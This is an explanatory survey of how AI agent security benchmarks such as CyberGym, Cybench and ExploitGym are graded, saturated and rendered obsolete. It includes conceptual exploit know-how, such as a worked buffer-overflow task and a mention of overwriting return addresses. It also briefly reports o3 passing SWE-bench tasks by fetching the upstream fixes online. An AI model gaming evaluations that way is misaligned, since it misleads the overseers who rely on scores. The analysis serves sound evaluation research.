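# Saturation and obsolescence of narrow security benchmarks for language model agents

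## What do security benchmarks ask an agent to do, and how are they scored?

A security benchmark for AI is a fixed set of hacking or defence tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers cite the scores when they release a model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) of Claude, Kimi and GLM all use its test. Many benchmarks cover one kind of flaw or one fixed task, and several stopped distinguishing between the best models within months. How much that matters depends on what the agent had to do and what the grader checked.

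An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell, a code browser or a debugger. The model issues a command, reads the output as text, and picks the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, provides its tools, prompts and memory, and sets limits on time and money. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the original harness for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. That harness kept only the starting prompt and the last three exchanges in memory, and it stopped the agent after 15 steps.

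Choices like these can affect a score more than the model does. Yan also describes tests on 40 simulated company networks. Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of them with one harness and in 37 with another, Incalmo, which gave the model five high-level actions in place of raw commands. Incalmo's designers ran the comparison, so the result warrants some caution, but the gap is very large. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

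### Vulnerabilities and their families

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular program that lets someone do what its owner meant to forbid. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of the types of mistake that underlie vulnerabilities. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* distinguishes CWE numbers, which identify types of mistake, from CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws in specific products.

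A vulnerability family is a group of flaws with the same root cause. Some examples:

- Buffer overflow: a program copies input into a block of memory without checking that it fits.
- Insecure direct object reference (IDOR): a program returns or changes a record without checking that the user may access it. In the example in MITRE's *CWE-639*, a page lists only the customer's own invoices but will fetch any invoice whose number the customer supplies.
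- Server-side request forgery: a web server fetches whatever address a user gives it, which, as MITRE's *CWE-918* explains, can include internal admin panels that outsiders cannot reach.
- Smart-contract flaws: errors in programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, through which an attacker can drain funds.

Smart-contract flaws are a family only in a loose sense, because they share a target more than a root cause. The size of a family also depends on which level of the classification one uses. In MITRE's CWE catalogue, the stack-based overflow (CWE-121) is a variant of the out-of-bounds write, which is itself one of many memory errors. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), an unusually broad benchmark, covers 183 of the 956 active weaknesses in version 5.0 of the catalogue.

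### Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching

Security benchmarks test four kinds of work. To find an unknown flaw, an agent starts from the code or the running system, with little or no hint. To reproduce a known flaw, it receives a description and must write a proof of concept (PoC), an input that demonstrates the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. To exploit a flaw, it must also use the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's code. To patch a flaw, it must change the program so that the flaw is gone and everything else still works.

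Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Yan reports on ExploitBench, a set of 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Most of the publicly deployed models tested could trigger the bugs, but none managed to run code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview, then a research model, did so on 18. Zhang, Ji and colleagues built BountyBench from 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them but exploited only 32.5%. These figures date from the time of GPT-4.1 and are a poor guide to current performance, but they show that an agent's patching and exploitation scores can differ widely on the same flaws.

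What the agent has to do also depends on the information in the prompt. Wang and colleagues define four levels for each of their tasks. The first gives the agent only the vulnerable code. The second, their standard setting, adds a text description, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the fourth adds the official patch. Repair benchmarks vary just as much. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that many of them give the agent a description, a PoC or even the file and line, so it never has to search for the vulnerability.

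### One task from prompt to grade

Take an invented program, `labelprint`, which reads a file and prints a parcel label. It contains a classic overflow:

```c
char title[64];
strcpy(title, field);
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters up to and including the first zero byte. A title of 63 characters therefore fills the 64 bytes exactly, and a longer one runs past the end.

The prompt contains the source code of `labelprint` and a one-sentence description of a flaw: "The title reader copies the title field into a fixed buffer without checking its length." The agent has to produce a file that triggers the flaw. It works in a container (a sealed-off environment) that has a shell, a compiled copy of the program and a script for submitting files.

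The agent searches the code for the part that reads the title and finds the two lines. It submits a file of 200 letters, and the program prints "bad header" and exits normally. The agent then reads the file parser, learns that a valid file must begin with the four characters `LBL1`, and tries again with that header. This time the program stops with an error report.

That report comes from a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program to crash it when, say, a write lands outside its buffer. To grade the agent, the benchmark's software feeds the file to the vulnerable version, where the sanitizer must report a crash, and to a version with the official fix, where it must not. The fixed `labelprint` rejects long titles, so the agent passes. Wang and colleagues grade the same way.

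Small changes turn this task into the other kinds of work. If the sentence about the title field is removed, the agent has to find the flaw itself. An exploit has to go beyond a crash, for example by controlling what the program runs next. An attacker can do this by overwriting the return address, which is often stored near a buffer like this one and determines where the program continues after the current function. For a patch, the agent edits the two lines, and the grader tests the program again with the long title and with some ordinary labels.

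### What graders check and what escapes them

The two runs show that a crash disappeared between two versions, but not which flaw caused it. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) reviewed one complete run in which the model GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 of 1,507 reproduction tasks. They judged that 89 of the passing inputs hit some other flaw and that the evidence for 10 more was insufficient. Excluding these 99 passes lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. One task concerned a table parser in the font library HarfBuzz, but the model's input crashed a different parser, which the fixed version also happened to repair. Many of these verdicts came from a language model and still need independent validation, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

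A correct PoC can also be marked as a failure if the official fix is incomplete, because it crashes both the vulnerable and fixed versions. Ding and Wu flag 217 tasks in which the fixed version seems to retain part or all of the flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes a stricter check for admitting tasks to a benchmark, which also requires the crash to match the recorded error type. This screens out unrelated failures, although two different flaws can still produce the same type of crash.

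Many flaws cause no crash. One BountyBench task involves an IDOR flaw that lets one user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another user's project. No sanitizer will report this, because the program runs as written. BountyBench instead tests whether the project has disappeared from the database, and whether the same request fails once the code includes an authorization check. Someone has to write these tests for each task, which probably partly explains why security benchmarks so often use memory errors.

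Patches are harder to grade than attacks. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents on C and C++ flaws. The top three passed more than 97% of tasks when the grader only reran the original proof-of-concept input. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% when the grader used several crashing inputs per flaw, and to roughly half when it also checked that the program still behaved correctly. In an example from an older benchmark, an agent added a guard where the Ruby interpreter mruby crashed, but the mistake was in the compiler and could still cause crashes elsewhere.

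Another common way to score an agent is to check whether it has found a hidden flag. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the flag is a secret string that the solver must recover from deliberately vulnerable software, and the grader compares the submission with the real string. *ExploitGym* (2026) presents 898 exploitation tasks on real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. According to Yan, the agent proves its success on these tasks by retrieving a flag too. SCONE-Bench, which covers smart contracts, counts an attack as successful if the agent's simulated balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency.

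A flag is hard to guess, but a correct one doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent may have used an unrelated shortcut, so ExploitGym used two language models to read the transcripts. A missing flag also doesn't show whether the agent found and reproduced the flaw or never located it. Cybench partly addresses this with subtasks, each with its own question and answer.

For open-ended searches, a grader can compare the agent's list of suspected flaws with a list of labelled ones. A real flaw that nobody has labelled then counts as a false alarm. This is a realistic risk, since Wang and colleagues' agents found 10 previously unknown flaws while trying to reproduce known ones.

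The last option is to have a human or model judge read the submission. Human experts are slow and expensive. Model judges are cheap, but agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Ding and Wu had one model label every task twice and got the same answer on 92.9% of them, but they warn that the model can make the same mistake both times. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used panels of model judges to find gaps in their automatic checks and left the panels out of the score, which seems a sounder use of model judges than scoring.

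### From verdicts to scores

An agent's list of reported flaws can be scored on precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that are reported. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) describes a check of 30 scripts meant to demonstrate known vulnerabilities, each with a built-in test that indicates whether the flaw was triggered. The tests signaled success 17 times, but only 6 of those signals were genuine; the other 11 also appeared on patched software. The tests missed another 4 genuine signals.

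- Precision = 6 / 17 ≈ 0.35
- Recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.44

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. An agent that flags every function in a program has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 is low. Some of the false alarms in the study occurred because the script itself forced a crash, with a comment that it was there to "simulate vulnerability".

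For tasks with a simple pass or fail, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83. So an agent that usually fails on a single try will usually succeed at least once in five, but this only helps if the user can tell which try worked. An attacker often can, because a crash or a captured flag shows that the attempt succeeded, while a maintainer with five conflicting bug reports has no such check.

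The formula applies to a single task, and using a benchmark's average in it gives the wrong result. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass@1 of 67.1%. If every task had that same chance of success, pass@4 would be almost 99%, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues at Collinear AI measured a pass@4 of 79.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 of the 250 tasks on all four tries and 52 on none, so retries could help only with the 66 it solved on some tries but not others.

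### Narrow tests and broad ones

A benchmark can be narrow by family, by target or by task, and breadth in one respect often hides narrowness in another.

| Benchmark | Families | Targets | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Memory safety | 188 software projects | Mainly reproducing |
| ExploitBench | No single family | One program, V8 | Exploiting |
| SCONE-Bench | No single family | Smart contracts | Exploiting |
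| BountyBench | Nine of ten common web risks | 25 systems | Finding, exploiting, patching |
| CWE-bench | 185 weakness types | Open-source code in eight languages | Finding and patching |

There are three ways to compare models on security. A single-family benchmark is a fixed test set whose tasks all concern one vulnerability family, such as IDOR flaws. CyberGym comes close to this if memory safety counts as one large family. A specialised panel is a set of security tests that together cover different families, targets and stages of work, with a separate result for each test. A general leaderboard ranks models by one score that combines tests from many fields, and may include little or no security. Two models can tie on such a leaderboard even if one writes working exploits and the other can only trigger a crash.

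## When is a benchmark saturated, and when is it obsolete?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stagnation" when the top models are statistically alike but still well short of the maximum, because a new type of model could still pull ahead. In the paper's data, the top five models on LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, scored within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because models that all outperform people can still differ from one another.

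A benchmark is obsolete for a given purpose when it is no longer useful for that purpose, and saturation is only one way this can happen. A benchmark can be obsolete for ranking the best models and still be good enough for checking whether a cheap model meets a minimum standard.

### Why the maximum can lie below 100%

The functional ceiling is the highest score that a perfect solver could reach. It can fall below 100% because a description is too vague to identify the flaw, a grader rejects a correct answer, or a task has no solution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the ceiling at 95% for CyberGym, because about 5% of the descriptions are not specific enough, and at 65% for ExploitGym. ExploitGym's designers had estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws let an attacker run code of their own. If the ceiling is 65%, a model that scores 60% has solved about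 92% of the solvable tasks.

A good example from outside security is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

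That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The estimate is rough because OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" without saying how many are impossible. OpenAI also sells models that are ranked on these tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

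### How large a gap has to be

A score is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only a limited number of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the difference between two independent scores, the squared errors add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose one model scores 90% and another 95%. The table compares a test the size of Cybench (40 tasks) with one the size of CyberGym, for which Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 flaws.

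| | 40 tasks | 1,507 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at 90% | 4.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard error at 95% | 3.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 5.9 points | 1.0 points |
| The five-point gap, in standard errors | 0.9 | 5.2 |

Statisticians usually take a gap seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors. A five-point gap on 40 tasks is two extra solves, which could easily be luck, but on 1,507 tasks it is about 75 extra solves, which luck explains very poorly.

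This calculation simplifies by treating all runs as independent. Both models attempt the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison can often detect smaller gaps. But many CyberGym tasks come from the same software project, and a model that solves one may well solve others, which makes the true error larger than calculated.

The bigger problem is that the functional ceiling is uncertain. Suppose it is between 90% and 95%. If it is 95%, the leader has solved every solvable task and the runner-up has missed about one in twenty. If it is 90%, the runner-up may already have solved every solvable task, and the leader's extra passes come from tasks that no correct solution can pass, for instance through a crash in an unrelated part of the program. Those passes wouldn't be evidence of greater skill. Having 1,507 tasks doesn't help distinguish these cases, because more tasks from the same process would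 have the same share of faults.

depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* describes a "noisy practical ceiling" of this kind, and warns that the step from 90% to 95% may mostly reflect optimization for the benchmark. depthfirst is a security company with an internal test of its own, so it has some interest in retiring CyberGym. But Epoch AI also suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, even after its correction for vague descriptions.

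The two kinds of error combine on SWE-bench Verified. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the top ten agents scored between 76% and 80%, with neighbours at most 1.4 points apart. They calculated that the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. When they applied stricter tests, the median agent lost 17.7% of its passes, with losses ranging from 10.8% to 23.2% among the top 30 agents. This correction reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as randomly deleting the same share of passes would. The exact order of these agents is therefore essentially noise, although the correction narrowed the leading group from 23 agents to 5.

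Dong and colleagues argue that the tie is not due to a ceiling, because the ten agents together solve 91% of the tasks, which leaves room above 80%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of those solves are presumably among the passes that the stricter tests reject, and ten agents have ten chances to get past a faulty task. The 91% does show that the original tests can accept more than the rough ceiling of 84%.

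### How much a single task reveals

Even a test without any faults loses resolution as models approach its maximum. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together, can quantify this. In the two-parameter version, given in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), a model of ability θ solves a task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

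Here b is the difficulty of the task, defined as the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. The parameter a, called discrimination, is larger if the probability of success rises more steeply with ability.

The information in a task measures how precisely its result pins down θ. For a pass-or-fail result, it equals the squared slope of P divided by the variance of the result, which is P(1 − P). The slope of this curve is aP(1 − P), so

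information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

A task that the model solves half the time yields 0.25a² of information about its ability. At a 95% solve rate it yields 0.0475a², about a fifth as much, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth as much. If all 1,507 tasks were equally discriminating and the model solved each of them 95% of the time, they would provide as much information as 286 of them would at a 50% solve rate.

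Estimates of ability become less precise near the top of the scale, even though the standard error of the score shrinks from 90% to 95% in the table above. The score barely rises there when ability increases, and this outweighs the smaller standard error. On a test of equally difficult tasks, the error in the estimated ability is about 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%.

P refers to a single task, so an average score can mislead here as it did with pass@k. A model that averages 50% might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, and then hardly any task is informative about it. Claude Opus 5.5's results on CWE-bench partly followed this pattern, and fitted IRT models show a similar pattern elsewhere. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that in three of the safety tests it examines, a small minority of questions carries most of the information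 about a typical model. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the share of nearly uninformative questions is largest for the weakest and strongest models. Part of that result comes from treating each estimated difficulty as exact, and it largely disappears when the calculation allows for uncertainty in those estimates.

One can also define saturation task by task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a task as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous six months all solve it, and uses item response theory (IRT) to measure newer models on the remaining tasks. Its benchmarks include Cybench. Anyone with task-level results can use this check to see how many tasks can still distinguish between models, which the headline score does not show.

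### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence, from a study of 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew most of these from model developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025, taking only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. The sample covers knowledge, mathematics, coding and some agent tasks, but it has no test of finding vulnerabilities, so applying the results to security is an extrapolation.

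Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

If the gap is small compared with the error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, which gives R ≈ 0.30 and S ≈ 0.92.

That standard error is much larger than the usual formula would give for 500 tasks, because Akhtar and colleagues replace n with √n. They do this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, but it can greatly change how saturated an individual benchmark appears. If the highest and fifth-highest scores on 1,507 tasks are 95% and 90%, the index uses an effective size of 39 tasks and gives S ≈ 0.49, which counts as moderate saturation. With the full n, S is practically zero. When they tested the full n across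 their benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although the ranking hardly changed. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for declaring a particular one saturated.

With that caveat, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high, and 14 had at least 0.9. The index also uses the best observed score in place of the functional ceiling, so some of the 29 could be stagnating below that ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only around 79%.

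Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a consistent predictor in a regression that included the other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. The index uses the standard error, which depends on the number of test items, so if two tests have the same scores, the larger one gets a lower index.

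Hiding the answers made no detectable difference to whether a benchmark was saturated. This is one of the study's most quoted results, but I would put little weight on it because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so a sample this small could easily miss a real benefit from hiding the answers.

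Answer format (multiple-choice or free-form), use of question templates, and citation count also did not predict saturation, once age was taken into account. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Four causes of obsolescence

Saturation leaves a visible mark on the scores. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people thought it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which still had room at the top, later showed a large gap in exploit development. (Some of the confusion had another source: certain evaluators had tested an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview.)

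Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. To look for it in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from a release of the web framework Django. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. Contamination can also distort a benchmark whose scores are low and well spread out, because the ranking may partly reflect which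 models were trained on its tasks or answers.

A benchmark becomes obsolete when the flaws in it no longer occur in current software. Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, used to let a sum silently wrap around when it exceeded the largest storable number, and attackers exploited this. Since version 0.8, the language stops the transaction by default. An agent could do very well on a set of older contracts with this flaw and be of little use against new ones. ExploitGym has a related limitation because it deliberately turns off the standard protections around the software under attack, which ExploitBench leaves on. An exploit that succeeds in ExploitGym may therefore fail against the same program in normal use.

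A benchmark score is invalid if it never measured the intended skill. NIST, the American standards agency, found that o3 passed some SWE-bench Verified tasks by downloading a newer version of the library from GitHub, or installing it with a package manager, and reading how someone else had fixed the bug. This differs from contamination because the model got the answer from the internet during the test, not from its training. Blocking access to the newer code is a fairly simple fix, but the old scores remain unreliable.

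The causes call for different remedies, and a benchmark can suffer from several at once. Harder tasks help against saturation, but they don't reduce contamination if they come from the same public code, and they don't fix a grader that accepts incorrect solutions. SWE-bench Verified has had trouble with saturation, contamination and invalidity, so it is hard to say what the last few points of improvement in its scores meant.

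### Can a saturated test still serve weaker models?

A benchmark that is saturated for the best models is often still useful for comparing weaker ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that a task is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, so tasks that are trivial for the best models may be right for a small one. The older model GPT-4.1 reproduced only 11.6% of CyberGym's flaws in a May 2026 run published by the UK government's Inspect Evals project, while depthfirst reports that several companies now claim more than 90%. That gap leaves plenty of room to compare models that a defender might run cheaply on a large codebase.

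Uncertainty about the ceiling also matters much less for low scores. GPT-4.1 has solved 12.2% of the solvable tasks if the ceiling is 95%, and 12.9% if it is 90%. This difference is less than one percentage point, whereas the same uncertainty could erase the whole difference between two leading models.

Replacing a test with a harder one can make the ranking of weaker models less accurate. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When a pass meant matching the median human contestant, the top ten models released after 2025 were tied. Requiring models to match the contest winner split those ten into two groups, but gave 89% of the earlier models zero on every contest. Among the earlier models, agreement between the benchmark's ranking and their contest ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Comparing both strong and weak models requires tasks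 at both levels, or a score with more than two grades.

Developers of leading models tend to stop publishing results on old tests, so there may be no recent scores to compare with a small model's. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) has this problem with MATH-500 and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Indian models have their strongest results on these tests, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither. The paper also notes that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may leave out a test because of cost or an unflattering result.

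None of this makes a test useful if it is obsolete for another reason. Small models, like large ones, may have memorized public solutions, and a grader that accepts looked-up answers will accept them from a model of any size.

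## How quickly have security benchmarks been overtaken?

When Cybench and CyberGym came out, the best models solved less than a fifth of their tasks. Ten to eighteen months later, the best models solved most or all of them. The table compares the best result at launch with the best one published since. Most pairs of results differ in more than the model used, so the last column lists the other differences.

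| Benchmark | Best at launch | Best since | Months | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 CTF puzzles | 17.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, August 2024 | 100%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 18 | 35 puzzles; average of 30 tries at each |
| CyberGym Level 1: reproduce a described flaw (single models) | 17.9%, Claude Sonnet 4, June 2025 | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 | 12 | Launch scores cover only 300 tasks |
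| CyberGym Level 1 (purpose-built systems) | 17.9%, as above | 97.0%, seven models plus a fuzzer, August 2026 | 14 | As above; 60 rounds of development |
| SCONE-Bench: exploit 405 smart contracts | Main result in simulated dollars | 100%, Claude Mythos Preview, by June 2026 | At most 17 | Number of tries not stated |
| Zero Energy: take over a simulated company network | Every completed run, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Same | 0 | None |

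### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, solved seven of them without hints. The time the first human team took to solve each puzzle in competition is a rough measure of its difficulty. The hardest puzzle that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved had taken the first team 11 minutes. According to AI World, the hardest in the set took expert teams nearly 25 hours.

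TakeOverBench, a site that tracks tests of dangerous AI capabilities, lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its own tests, Anthropic then measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic left out five of the 40 puzzles because of limits in its infrastructure. This explains only part of the jump from 55% to 89%, because Opus 4.5 would have scored 78% on the full set even if it had failed all five. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of the rest.

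AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as a pass@30, but Anthropic's figure is the average over 30 tries at each puzzle, which is a much stricter measure. It also means that the functional ceiling of those 35 puzzles is about 100%, so a stronger model could not score meaningfully higher on them.

InterCode-CTF is another set of flag puzzles. Epoch AI includes it in a combined index of cyber skill. Epoch's scores for it come from Lyptus Research, which ran the benchmark while studying the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. TakeOverBench considered InterCode-CTF but chose Cybench, partly because Cybench had an active leaderboard with current models. A benchmark can fall out of use this way even if its scores are still informative.

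### How CyberGym works

Wang and colleagues took CyberGym's 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something crashes. The flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025 and come from 188 projects, such as the video library FFmpeg. For each flaw, the researchers searched a day's code changes for the one that stopped the crash, which gave them the code before and after the fix. The crashing input that OSS-Fuzz had found proves that the task can be solved.

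The agent receives a description that GPT-4.1 rewrote from the developers' note on the fix. GPT-4.1 also filtered out notes that were too vague. In a human check of 300 cases, the filter's precision was 96%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's later estimate that about 5% of the descriptions are not specific enough.

Two studies cited by Wang and colleagues gave good reason to expect the test to last. In one, human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In the other, fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects.

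CyberGym has four levels of information, from Level 0 (only the code) to Level 3 (everything up to and including the official fix). Level 0 corresponds to searching for unknown flaws. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, and corresponds to a researcher working from a public report. Level 3 represents an attacker studying a newly released patch to attack people who haven't installed it yet.

Nearly all published results are for Level 1. It is the main task in the paper and the only level ranked on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard, so companies have to run it to compare their results with others'. Level 0 is also awkward to grade, because an agent given no description may find a real flaw other than the intended one. Its input will then usually crash the fixed version too, which counts as a failure. The same Berkeley group has since published CyberGym-E2E, which tests discovery and patching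 as well.

### From 18% to 97% on CyberGym

At launch in June 2025, the best result was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands harness. The current version of the paper also covers GPT-5, released that August, which scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. The commonly quoted launch figure of "about 20%" is a fair summary of the top scores.

Tech Jack Solutions cautions that the paper's scores come from a subset of 300 tasks, while Anthropic later ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507. At a score of 20%, the standard error on 300 tasks is about 2.3 points, so the difference in task sets can't explain much of a 60-point rise unless the subset was very unrepresentative.

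In late 2025, the best published score on CyberGym was about 28%. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the company reached about 53% by giving the agent better tools and a better architecture. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 50%, so a new model nearly matched the gain from depthfirst's engineering. AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* lists 66.6% for Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI uses a corrected figure of 74%. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026.

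Single models have hardly improved on that since. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over Mythos 5 is 1.8 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if all 1,507 tasks are treated as independent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 84.5%.

Nearly all of the progress since April has come from systems that security companies built around one or more models. Microsoft's MDASH scored 88.45% in May and 91.0% by August. TrendAI (2026), the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, says a rival set a record of 93.2% on 8 August, and announced its own score of 97% on 26 August. Nine days later, The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked 'most powerful cyber-defence AI' globally* (2026) reported that Dream, an AI security company,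 claimed first place with 96.6%. NSFOCUS, another security company, has also claimed first place, with 95.02%. GCSA, with 91.3%, claims only to be among the systems above 90%.

These are all vendors' claims. According to a note in the Japanese version of TrendAI's announcement, teams evaluate their own systems and submit the results, and Berkeley did not run TrendAI's system or certify its score. In the English press release, however, TrendAI calls the result "CyberGym's validation". The CyberGym results that LLM Stats listed for seven models in June 2026 were also all self-reported by the developers, and none were verified.

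### What the highest CyberGym scores measure

TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* describes a system that uses Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model and six others in supporting roles. The system stores the outcome of every attempt and reuses crashing inputs that worked on related tasks. About 30% of its successful inputs came from fuzzing and similar methods, with no call to a language model, so they are not evidence of what AI models can do. That share is less surprising than TrendAI makes it sound, because a fuzzer originally found all of these flaws.

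TrendAI also mentions 60 rounds of development, and the CyberGym leaderboard counts a task as solved if any one trial succeeds. Suppose every unsolved task got another try in each round, with a 5% chance of success per try. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

TrendAI's system learns from earlier tries, so its tries were certainly not independent, but many rounds can still raise a score substantially. Its 97% is therefore not comparable with Mythos Preview's 83.1%, which is a pass@1 score (one try per task).

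NSFOCUS reports a pass@1 for a single model, GLM-5.3. The model passed 1,432 tasks in NSFOCUS's harness, compared with 1,286 in the run that Ding and Wu reviewed, a gain of almost ten percentage points. The previous version, GLM-5.2, scored only 1.39 points lower than GLM-5.3 in NSFOCUS's harness. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so CyberGym can barely detect a model upgrade when the harness is this well suited to the benchmark.

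Epoch AI's estimated ceiling of 95% corresponds to about 1,432 tasks. NSFOCUS claims exactly that number and TrendAI claims about 1,460, so either the estimate is slightly too low or some of their inputs crash the program through a flaw other than the one described.

Using newer vulnerabilities does not give models much more room to improve. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, built CyberBench from vulnerabilities that postdate CyberGym's collection period, and it tests patches as well as PoCs. In November 2026, the leading model scored about 80% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both scored about 78%, roughly a tenth of a point apart. High scores on newer vulnerabilities make it less likely that memorized answers explain most of the rise on CyberGym. But CyberBench's overall score combines patches and PoCs, so it can't be compared directly with a CyberGym score.

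### Smart contracts and a simulated network

SCONE-Bench covers a narrower range of targets than CyberGym but requires more of the agent. Anthropic collected 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent receives a contract's code and has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Anthropic mainly reports the simulated money stolen, while Epoch AI instead reports the share of contracts exploited within eight tries.

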